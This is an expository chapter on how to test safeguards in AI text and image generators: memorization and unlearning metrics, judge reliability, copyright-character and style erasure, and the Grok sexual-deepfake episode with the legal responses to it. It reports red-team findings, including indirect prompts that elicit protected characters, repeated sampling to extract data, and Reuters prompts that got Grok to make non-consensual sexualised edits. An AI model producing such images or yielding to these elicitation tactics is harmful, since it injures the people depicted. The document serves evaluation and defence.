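Removing facts about real people is difficult to study because nobody knows everything a model's training data contains about them. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore invented 200 authors for *TOFU* and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all of them, tried to remove up to a tenth of the authors, and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods they tried worked well.

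Removing a real person would probably be harder still. A woman's address may appear in a document about her husband, and her employer in a list of conference speakers. To remove such facts, a company would have to find documents that may not be mainly about her and distinguish her from everyone else with the same name.

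## Testing whether a safeguard worked

For real works, categories or people, testers rarely have a clean comparison model like the one in *TOFU*, so their conclusions depend heavily on how they design the test. They have to choose the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt, the judge that decides whether an output is forbidden, and the score that summarizes those decisions. They also have to check that the model can still produce legitimate outputs.

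### Repeated attempts

A user who doesn't get a forbidden output can try again. Many tests of memorization in language models don't account for this because they use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same answer every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets the definition if a model given the preceding text has a probability of at least p of producing the passage exactly in one or more of n attempts.

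Let p_z be the chance of success on one attempt. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

If an output has a 0.1% chance of appearing on each attempt, a tester has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once in 1,000 attempts and needs 2,302 attempts to reach 90%. For most language models, the tester can calculate p_z from a single run, as in the experiments on memorized books. Image generators provide no such number, so the tester has to generate many pictures and count how often the output appears.

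Greedy decoding can miss a passage because of one token. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the correct token was the model's second choice at one point, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and did not return to the passage. With ordinary sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt. Across 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the model Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. Lucky guesses don't explain these extractions, because with p set to 0.9 and 500,000 attempts allowed, the rate was 4.4% for the training emails and only 0.3% for emails the model had never seen.

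Language models that generate text by diffusion need a small change to the method. These models can fill in the blanks in a different order each time, which changes p_z, so *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages p_z over several runs. The paper also shows that exact copying generally becomes more likely as the number of generation steps rises, so a tester should use as many steps as the real service does.

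When the secret is a fact, the model can reveal it in many different words. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores each of k answers for how much it reveals, keeps the highest score, and averages these over the questions. On TOFU, an unlearning method called LoUK scored 0.049 with one answer and 0.602 with 128. A model that had never trained on the facts being tested rose similarly, from 0.169 to 0.622, presumably because some of its many guesses were right. Two other methods, NPO and GradDiff, reached 0.745 and 0.835, which is better evidence that they had not fully removed the facts. Without a control like this, a worst-case score counts correct guesses as leaks.

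### When a test finds no failures

A safeguard can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

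Many published tests are much smaller. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) reports that a safeguard reduced the number of copies from 78 to 0 in 200 generated pictures. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who makes 100 pictures from each of 30 prompts has 3,000 pictures but has tried only 30 prompts.

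Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable depends on the harm. If a service bans lingerie, a million requests might produce 1,000 pictures that break the rule. These would embarrass the operator, but each would do little damage. At the same rate, somebody who wants a fake nude of a former partner would have a 63% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 attempts. A simple program could make that many attempts overnight, and a single success could do lasting harm.

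To keep that person's chance below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to involve the same victim, because the average rate over thousands of people can be low even when the rate for one of them is high. Limiting each user to ten attempts would be easier and would also reduce the chance to about 1%, as long as the user could not open more accounts.

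### Testing for copies

An average similarity score can hide an exact copy. If a prompt produces four pictures whose similarities to a protected photograph are 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the average is 0.275. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.5 for a template copy, but the photographer could reasonably object to the first picture. Zhao and colleagues reported averages over four pictures per prompt in their tests of GUARD.

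Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show how much the choice of score affects the number of memorized images a test identifies. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 61 images it was known to have memorized. When they scored each image by its median similarity to the generated pictures, their test identified 36 of the 61. When they used the highest similarity among 12 pictures instead, it identified about 46. A simple threshold of 0.5 caught nine images that the median had missed. For these nine, typically only 7% of the generated pictures were copies.

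At a copy rate of 7%, a test with four pictures has about a 25% chance of including a copy, and a test with ten has a 52% chance. A tester would need 42 pictures for a 95% chance. Recent studies often use fewer. For example, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) uses eight per prompt.

The same problem can make a safeguard look better than it is. Majhi and Bagchi tested one that adjusts the prompt's embedding to prevent copying. At its milder setting, the median test no longer identified any of the 36 images, but 21 images still had at least one output with a similarity above 0.5, compared with 39 before.

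Item-level tests also need suitable controls. A caption describes its picture, so an image generated from that caption will usually resemble the original more than it resembles a random photograph, even if the model copied nothing. When Majhi and Bagchi ignored this, their test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 images that the model had not memorized. They fixed this by comparing each memorized image's score with scores for similar images that the model had not memorized.

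Testers should also compare every output with every protected work. On Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi found no memorized images when they compared each output only with the image belonging to its prompt, although 1,184 of 1,576 outputs copied some image in the collection. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing each output with all 500 reference images and keeping the highest similarity.

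Finally, testers should try more than the original caption or opening text. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) planted a secret that a language model would reveal in response to a special trigger, then applied unlearning until a standard check no longer detected the secret. The trigger still recovered it every time.

### Testing for categories

When testing a category-level safeguard, the variety of prompts matters more than the number of attempts at each. The prompts should include plain requests, indirect ones that never name the forbidden content, and adversarial ones. The share of harmful outputs is a reasonable score when each failure does about the same damage, but testers should report it separately for each kind of harm and each kind of prompt.

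The tool used to judge a safeguard should be independent of it, but the tests of Safe Denoiser used NudeNet, a nudity detector, which was not. NudeNet results are also hard to compare across studies because researchers use it differently. Li and colleagues count detections that score above 0.45 in their tests of CeFlune, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 and Kil and colleagues use 0.8 in a comparison. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so an image of a family in swimwear could count as a failure.

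In the tests of VisualErase by Xiang and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the tool used to detect nudity. Under one attack, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases as nude, but a stricter check that combined NudeNet with the vision-language model LlavaGuard flagged none. NudeNet's false alarms included armour, puppets, covered people and blurred shapes. However, the stricter check missed four of the 19 explicit pictures in a set of 83 that people had labelled. The researchers also chose its thresholds using those 83 pictures, so it may do worse on new ones.

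A safeguard can make the classifier used to test it less accurate. *EMMA* (2025) found, using hand-labelled outputs, that classifiers that worked well on an ordinary model's pictures did much worse on pictures made after concept erasure. Testers therefore need to check the classifier on pictures from the protected model. A low rate of flagged pictures is also not enough to show that a safeguard worked, as Kil and colleagues point out, because the pictures may no longer show what the user asked for.

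### How far automated judges agree with people

Many researchers now use general vision-language models as judges because no specialised classifier exists for what they want to check. *GEM* (2026), for example, uses Gemini to check whether a picture contains Pikachu. Such judges do well on clear factual questions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic pass-or-fail decisions about generated pictures matched those of people on 95.3% of 365 questions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), three leading models each agreed with people on about 85% of 5,924 yes-or-no decisions.

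A model's judgments agree with people's less often when the question requires close inspection. On 117 questions in *GenOlympiad* that depended on evidence in the picture, the model's direct answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. An extra step that tied each answer to the evidence raised this to 91.5%. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the automatic judge was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text, so it could also overlook damage that a safeguard does to ordinary pictures.

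Judging degree is also hard for models. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested whether models and people agreed on which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly. The three models agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.55), but the best model's kappa with the majority of people was only 0.30, and the other two scored 0.12 to 0.14. Two models that agree may therefore be making the same mistake. The people's kappa with one another was also only 0.30, so the question itself was hard.

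Agreement with experts also varies by model. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), the kappa between models and experts ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 on the same 2,400 outputs.

A model that usually agrees with human judges can still get the attack success rate wrong. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three people on 46 of 50 answers to harmful requests (92%). It counted 36 answers as successful attacks (72%), while the majority counted 40 (80%), so all four disagreements must have been attacks that the model missed.

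People disagree most about categories that depend on context. In *RISE* (2026), the kappa among three annotators was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. *RISE* corrected some of its automatic results by labelling a sample by hand and multiplying the share of pictures the automatic judge flagged by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add the harmful pictures that the judge missed. To estimate those, a tester also has to label some pictures that the judge passed. If a judge flags 10% of pictures and is right about 80% of them, the corrected rate is 8%. If 2% of the remaining 90% are also harmful, the true rate is 9.8%.

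### Testing for people

A nudity classifier doesn't check who is in a picture, so it would pass a coffee advert that shows an actor without their consent. A person-level test needs a judge that can recognise individuals.

Many researchers use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to check who appears in generated pictures. *UnHype* (2026) follows a common design, in which a single model has to stop depicting 100 celebrities but still be able to depict 100 others. The prompts come from five templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name.

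This design cannot test protection for a private person, because the detector recognises only a fixed list of celebrities. It would find no pictures of a schoolteacher whether or not the safeguard worked. The detector is also unreliable when few failures remain. Li and colleagues used both GIPHY and the vision-language model LLaVA to test semantic steering on Stable Diffusion 3.5. After steering, GIPHY detected the celebrity in 2.0% of pictures and LLaVA in 0.2%. They also ranked two of the competing methods in opposite orders. In the VisualErase tests, GIPHY classified eight pictures from three of the attacks as Taylor Swift, but Xiang and colleagues thought none of the eight resembled her.

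A better test could use volunteers who are not famous. Testers would train the generator on some photographs of each volunteer and keep others back. They would prompt it for close-ups, profiles, crowd scenes and adverts, using names, nicknames, descriptions and uploaded photographs. A face matcher that is not part of the safeguard would compare the generated images with the photographs kept back, and people who know the volunteers would say whom they recognise.

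Pictures of siblings, lookalikes and people with the same name would serve as controls, showing how often the matcher confuses two people and whether the safeguard blocks somebody who has given permission. The volunteers would also approve some uses, which the safeguard should allow. The main score should be the failure rate for the worst-protected volunteer, since the average could be good even if the safeguard often failed that person.

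### Damage to legitimate outputs

Researchers usually check for damage with two scores. FID compares two collections of pictures. A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score compares the average features (μ) of the two collections and how the features vary together (Σ):

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean that the collections are more alike. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its prompt, averaged over many pictures. Researchers mostly compute both scores on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

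What FID measures depends on which images the edited model's pictures are compared with. *TRCE* (2025) compares them with the original model's pictures, so a low score means that little has changed. Other studies compare them with real photographs, and an edited model can then score better than the original while following prompts less well. In the VisualErase tests of Van Gogh removal, the MACE method improved FID from 14.0 to 12.4, but the CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 23.5.

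Both scores can miss serious damage to a narrow subject. Suppose a nudity safeguard ruins every anatomy drawing, halving each drawing's CLIP score from 0.30 to 0.15, and one prompt in 1,000 asks for such a drawing. The average score falls only to 0.29985, too small a drop to notice. In *UnHype*, removing nudity also partly suppressed pictures of naked mole rats, nude-coloured lipstick and a medical anatomy textbook. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that erasure damaged subjects that looked similar to the target, and that CLIP scores often did not reflect the distortions.

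The remedy is to test these neighbouring subjects separately. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) removes each of 13 concepts in turn and generates ten pictures of each of the other 12. Some methods for removing Van Gogh also damaged pictures of churches and pictures in Picasso's style. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) removes Snoopy and reports a separate FID for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators.

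### A test for each unit

The table gives a suitable test for each unit of harm. The numbers of samples are starting points, and rarer or more serious failures require more.

| | Works | Categories | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Original captions or opening text, paraphrases and other inputs that might trigger a copy | Thousands of plain, indirect and adversarial requests | Names, nicknames, descriptions and uploads, for several views and contexts |
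| Samples | At least 42 per prompt, to catch copies that appear 7% of the time | A few per prompt | At least 3,000 per person, to show a rate below 0.1% |
| Judge | Copy detector that checks each output against every protected work | Classifier independent of the safeguard, checked against human labels | Independent face or voice matcher, plus people who know the subject |
| Score | Highest similarity for each work, or the chance of a copy in n attempts | Share of harmful outputs for each kind of harm and prompt | Failure rate for the worst-protected person |
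| Controls | Similar works that the model has not memorized | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | Lookalikes, relatives and namesakes |
| Outputs that must survive | New pictures of the same subject, licensed copies, lawful quotations | Medical, educational and artistic uses that the policy allows | Uses the person has approved, other people, lawful news and satire |

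## Characters, artistic styles and sexual deepfakes

Some of the outputs that people complain about most do not fit neatly into any of these tests. A studio's character appears in thousands of different pictures, so a detector that compares an output with each of them can still miss a new picture of the character. An artist's style is harder to define, and copyright generally does not protect it. A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual picture or video of a real person, and neither a nudity detector nor a face matcher is enough on its own to recognise one.

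### The Snoopy problem

In 2023, the law professor Matthew Sag described the "Snoopy problem". Image generators can draw a recognisable Snoopy, the beagle from the *Peanuts* comics, without copying any particular drawing. The model learns his ears, nose and outline from many different pictures, much as it learns a politician's face, so removing duplicates from the training data does little to stop it from drawing him. Sag concluded that the more abstractly the law protects something, the more likely a model is to copy it.

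American courts use a test that suits characters better than measuring an image's distance from existing drawings. In a 2015 case about Batmobile replicas, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects a character that has physical and conceptual qualities, is recognisable wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive. A character detector should therefore work more like a face matcher than a copy detector, recognising the same character in new poses.

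A detector also has to distinguish versions of a character. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in the United States in 2024, but Disney still owns later versions. A detector that can't tell these versions apart would block drawings that Americans may now legally make.

### Characters that nobody asked for

Users can get a protected character without naming it. In January 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney drew characters from *Toy Story* when they asked only for "animated toys". When Disney and Universal sued the company, they alleged that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" had produced Spider-Man, according to *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney*.

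Later in 2024, He, Huang and colleagues studied such prompts systematically, using 50 popular characters. They found that a few generic words, such as "videogame" and "plumber" for Mario, could make a model generate the character. Rewriting the user's prompt to remove the character, as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did, was not enough to prevent this. Rewriting worked better when combined with a negative prompt containing the character's name and related words.

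The problem persisted in October 2026, when the start-up VN.ai published tests of 15 image and video generators. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* reports that all 15 produced a protected character at least once without being given its name. Midjourney v8.1 did so most often. It also put characters in unsuitable scenes, such as violent ones, for 37% of text prompts. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had improved markedly after studios sent the company legal demands, so at least some of these outputs are preventable. VN.ai sells copyright checks for generative AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems.

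Steering can remove a character while keeping much of what the user described. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, use two prompts. The positive prompt describes the wanted features without naming the character, and the negative prompt names the character. At each step, the program estimates r, which is how many times more likely the unfinished picture is under the negative prompt than under the positive one. It then pushes the picture away from the negative prediction with strength

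λ = αr / (1 + α − αr),

where the operator chooses α. With α = 1, the strength is about 0.05 when r is 0.1, 1 when r is 1, and 3 when r is 1.5. It grows without limit as r approaches 2. In theory, this prevents generation from ever entering the region where the unwanted pictures dominate. In practice, a program moves in steps of finite size and may need a cap on the strength, so it loses the guarantee.

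In one example, the researchers removed Mickey Mouse but kept the round black ears, red shorts, yellow shoes and white gloves. In another, they removed the spider emblem from Spider-Man's suit but kept its colours and detailed structure. A studio might well argue that the second picture still shows Spider-Man. The researchers give no success rates for characters.

The same formula also reduced the success rate of nudity attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 15.2% to 6.3%, but the preparation was different. For this test, Liao and colleagues had to train two add-ons, one on safe pictures and one on unsafe ones.

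An operator who wants to block copyrighted characters therefore needs several safeguards together. A name filter handles direct requests with little computation. Requests like "Superhero fight scene", which don't name a character, require a detector that recognises characters in finished pictures. Steering can then produce a replacement instead of a refusal. The operator also needs a record of licences and expired copyrights. This record has to cover more than characters, since Disney's short-lived licence to OpenAI also included costumes, props, vehicles and environments, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*.

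### The studios' lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The court has joined the two cases for all purposes, including trial, as PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* records. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the studios' focus on outputs could weaken a defence that has helped language model developers, namely that training is fair use when the results do not resemble the training material.

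A June 2026 ruling affects how the parties can prove that safeguards work or fail. Midjourney wanted to see every prompt that the studios' lawyers had tried before suing, including those that produced nothing useful. The court refused because the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking. It added that these prompts were a tiny part of a case involving "tens of millions of subscriber prompts", which the parties planned to sample statistically.

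Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. This concern is reasonable, because if lawyers try 500 prompts and file the ten best results, they prove that the model can draw a character but not how often it does. But it would be more useful to know how often real users get the characters with whatever safeguards Midjourney had at the time, and a fair sample of subscribers' prompts would show that.

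The studios will also be able to examine the training data. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with their captions. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios could then count how many pictures of each character the models were trained on and check whether the captions named the character.

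Midjourney is trying to remove from the case the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement. It relies on the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which limited the liability of internet providers for what their customers copy. OpenAI had already used this strategy successfully, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Law360 reports that the studios replied in August, arguing that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The judge had not ruled by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins this point, it will still face the claim that it infringes copyright directly.

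The same three studios are suing the Chinese company MiniMax over its video generator, Hailuo AI. In May 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training and in outputs that were "near perfect likenesses" of their characters. According to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026), the judge wrote that they had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not settle whether MiniMax infringed the studios' copyrights.

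### Four versions of *The Scream*

Copyright protects a painting but generally not its style. Many safeguard developers still treat an artist's style as something to remove. Kim and colleagues tried this with Safe Denoiser, which steers image generation away from example pictures.

They distinguish prompts that name a protected work, prompts that describe it without naming it, and prompts that do neither but still lead the model to imitate it. A safeguard that checks the wording of prompts can't detect the third kind. Their example of this kind is "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings". Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated pictures in the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt mentions neither the painter nor the painting.

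The researchers then used four versions of *The Scream*, two from 1893 and one each from 1895 and 1910, as the negation set. This removed Munch's style but kept Barbie. Adding SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding, produced both modern and classical pictures, again without Munch's style.

This demonstration uses a few pictures from one prompt, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the method works or how it affects similar styles. The four versions also share nearly the same composition, with a figure clutching its face on a bridge under a wavy sky, so the program may have avoided that composition more than Munch's way of painting. To check this, a tester could request a scene quite different from *The Scream*, such as a landscape or a group portrait, in Munch's style and see whether the style survived.

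The example also shows how hard it is to decide what to protect. The program removed what came from Munch and kept Barbie. Munch died in 1944, so his paintings are out of copyright in most countries, but Barbie is a valuable brand that belongs to Mattel.

### Whether to block styles

Most artists who ask for their styles to be blocked are alive. The Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski found in 2022 that people had put his name in tens of thousands of prompts, and that searches for his work had begun to return imitations. He argued that developers should leave living artists' work out of the training data. His name had much less effect in Stable Diffusion 2, released later that year, mainly because the model used a different text encoder. Users later shared a LoRA file that restored the model's ability to imitate his style.

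There is a good economic case for blocking. A client who can generate a passable imitation of Rutkowski's work in seconds may not commission him, and the generator can imitate him partly because it was trained on his pictures. In a 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office accepted that large numbers of pictures in an artist's style could harm the market for that artist's work, and that courts could consider this when deciding whether the training was fair use, though it did not say that the artist owned the style.

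The case against protecting artistic style is that artists have always borrowed styles from one another. If a painter could own loose brushwork and strong colours, later painters would need permission to use them. The Copyright Office considered a new right in artistic style in 2024 and declined to recommend one. Technical safeguards make this problem worse because their effects spread beyond the targeted artist's style. As described earlier, some methods for removing Van Gogh's style also damaged pictures of churches and pictures in Picasso's style.

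Artists have also tried trade dress law, which protects a distinctive appearance that buyers use to identify a product's maker. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* lists a trade dress claim against Midjourney among those brought by a group of artists. A judge let the claim proceed in 2024 without deciding whether it was valid. If it succeeded, it would protect an appearance that buyers associate with a particular artist, even if no single picture had been copied.

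As a compromise, OpenAI's image generators refuse requests for the style of a living artist but allow broader styles, including those of studios. This is why users could share large numbers of pictures resembling Studio Ghibli films in March 2025. This rule seems more defensible than steering a generator away from an artist's pictures, because it stops a service from trading on a living person's name but leaves everyone free to describe the colours, brushwork or lighting they want. Its weakness is that a user who can describe a style well can get much the same picture.

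### A rule with three conditions

Nobody seriously disputes that sexual deepfakes should be blocked, but the rule against them is more complicated than it looks. A picture x breaks it if

sexual(x) AND identifiable(x) AND NOT consented(x).

All three conditions have to hold. A filter that checks only one makes predictable mistakes, as the next table shows for a service that allows adult content.

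| Picture | Filter for sexual content | Filter for real people | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude of an invented person | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Politician giving a speech | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Adult performer's own explicit advert | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Nude made from a former partner's photograph | Blocks | Blocks | Forbids |
| Colleague's office photograph, edited to show a skimpy bikini | May allow | Blocks | Forbids |

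Blocking a picture only if both filters flag it corrects the first two rows but not the third, because neither filter has information about what the performer agreed to. The operator needs a consent register of the kind described earlier to correct that row.

Requiring both filters to flag a picture also makes it easier to miss a violation. Suppose the sexual-content filter flags 95% of the forbidden pictures and the filter for real people flags 90%. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 85.5% of them. An operator can compensate by making each filter more sensitive, since a false alarm from one filter alone does not block a picture. With detection rates of 99% and 98%, the pair would catch about 97%.

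This sensitivity means that more pictures meeting only one condition are wrongly blocked. Suppose that, at the more sensitive setting, the filter for real people wrongly flags 20% of invented faces. The pair would then block about 20% of nudes of invented people, because the sexual-content filter correctly flags nearly all of them. If the sexual-content filter wrongly flags 10% of ordinary pictures of invented people in clothes, the pair would block only 2% of those.

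Combining fixed thresholds is not enough for the last row of the table. A swimwear shop has good reason to show a woman in a bikini, so a general filter should allow the picture. The same picture is degrading if somebody made it from a colleague's office photograph. The threshold for "sexual" should therefore be much lower when the picture shows a real person who has not agreed to it.

Editing services have one advantage here, because they can assume that anyone in an uploaded photograph is a real person. They can refuse any edit that removes clothing or adds sexual content unless there is proof of consent.

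No such check exists when people run a model on their own computers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces how sexual deepfake images became easy to make this way. Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022 with weights that anyone could download, training data that included pornography, and a safety filter that users could switch off. A month later, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach a model somebody's face from three to five photographs. Most victims until then had been celebrities, but with DreamBooth a few pictures from a school yearbook or a social media account were enough to make a deepfake of someone.

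Kamachee and colleagues contrast this with DALL·E 2, released the same year. OpenAI kept its weights private, filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the outputs and suspended suspicious users. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of individuals on a large scale, although some researchers got it to produce sexual content. The comparison suggests that imperfect safeguards can work well together if users cannot remove them, though it cannot show which measures mattered most.

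The same may be happening with video. In searches of six Reddit forums in 2025, the openly available model Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the results about video models on the pornographic forums and 16% on the others. The researchers could not count deepfakes directly, so they assumed that general pornographic use was a reasonable proxy for deepfake use.

### Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any picture posted there by using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users replied to women's photographs asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly under the women's own posts, where the victims could see both the requests and the pictures.

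The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's pictures. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones. It did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so its total includes an unknown number of images of invented people and images that users had made from pictures of themselves. The estimate therefore covers only the first of the three conditions.

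X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace but did not change what subscribers could ask for, and Grok's separate app remained open to non-subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

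The second change follows the three-condition rule fairly closely: it sets a low threshold for sexual content and assumes that nobody has consented. But it proved difficult to put into practice. In tests that began around the time of the announcement, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told Grok that the people shown had not agreed to the edits. Grok still produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round about two weeks later.

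Governments reacted quickly:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January.
- The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission did so on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop making the pictures.
- In February, Britain brought into force an offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. Its definition of "intimate" includes people in underwear.
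- In March, a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of disobedience.
- In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make such images to the AI Act.

The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, but the House of Representatives must also approve it. The bill would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The main existing US law on the subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers exposed genitals, exposed female nipples and sexual acts. It does not fit the Grok pictures well, because it usually does not cover a fake picture of a woman in an opaque bikini.

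### Hash lists and the 48-hour rule

Victims can also try to stop pictures from spreading. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL since 2021, lets adults protect an intimate image without uploading it. A program on the victim's device computes a hash, and StopNCII sends only the hash to participating companies, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. If somebody uploads a matching picture to one of these services, the company can block it. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures taken before a person turned 18.

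The Take It Down Act has a similar name but works through legal notices. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act covers deepfakes if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real pictures.

Both systems define the harm by the person and then search for the file, as the NO FAKES bill would. This works well for a private photograph that a former partner has leaked, because every copy resembles the one original, but it works badly for deepfakes. If somebody makes 100 fake nudes of a woman and posts one, she can report it and the platform will remove it and its copies. The other 99 have different poses and backgrounds, so their hashes don't match. The duty to remove identical copies covers even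 less than perceptual hashing does.

Removal is also slow compared with generation. A platform has 48 hours to remove an image, and at the rate estimated for Grok, the service would have produced about 545,000 more sexualised images, of many different people, in that time. The victim also has to know that a picture exists, and to use StopNCII she needs a copy of it. She may never see a picture shared in a private chat group.

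A platform could look for new fakes by searching uploads for sexual pictures and comparing the faces in only those pictures with the faces of enrolled victims. This would again combine filters, and it would find pictures that hash matching cannot. But it would carry the privacy risks of any face register, and a false match would link a victim to somebody else's pornography. It would be sensible to make this optional for victims and to have a trained person check each match.

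Like the NO FAKES bill, the removal duty gives platforms a reason to take down lawful posts. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, supported the Act's criminal provisions but warned that people could misuse its removal system.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties under the Act from platforms that fail to remove images, and it reminded large companies of this duty shortly before the deadline. Prosecutors can charge people who publish the images, who face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. In April 2026, a man in Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act, after pleading guilty to offences that included publishing sexual deepfakes. Such a conviction may deter others, but it comes long after the images have spread.

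### Child sexual abuse material

The rule for child sexual abuse material has no consent condition, because a child cannot consent. A realistic sexual picture of a child is illegal in many countries even if the child is invented. It still matters a great deal whether the child is real, because a real child may need rescuing. The work of finding these pictures and helping the victims has three parts that depend on one another.

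Companies use hashes to find known material. Analysts at bodies such as NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirm that a picture is illegal and add its hash to a shared list. Companies compare uploads with the list, so their staff rarely need to look at the same picture again. This is essential because there are so many files. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) notes that reports to NCMEC contained over 100 million files in 2023, up from 88 million the year before.

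Developers can use the same lists to clean their training data. In 2025, NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with generative AI, the great majority from Amazon, which had found matches with known material while checking training data. That total is therefore not a count of new AI images. Neither are the earlier figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite, 4,700 reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, which include grooming guides and apps that undress people as well as generated pictures.

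Classifiers look for material that is not on any hash list, including newly generated pictures. They have to determine both whether a picture is sexual and whether it shows a child, and age is hard to judge when the person is a teenager or a young-looking adult. A human reviewer therefore needs to check flagged pictures before anyone is accused. Once analysts confirm that a new picture is illegal, they can add its hash to the list, and other companies can block copies without a classifier.

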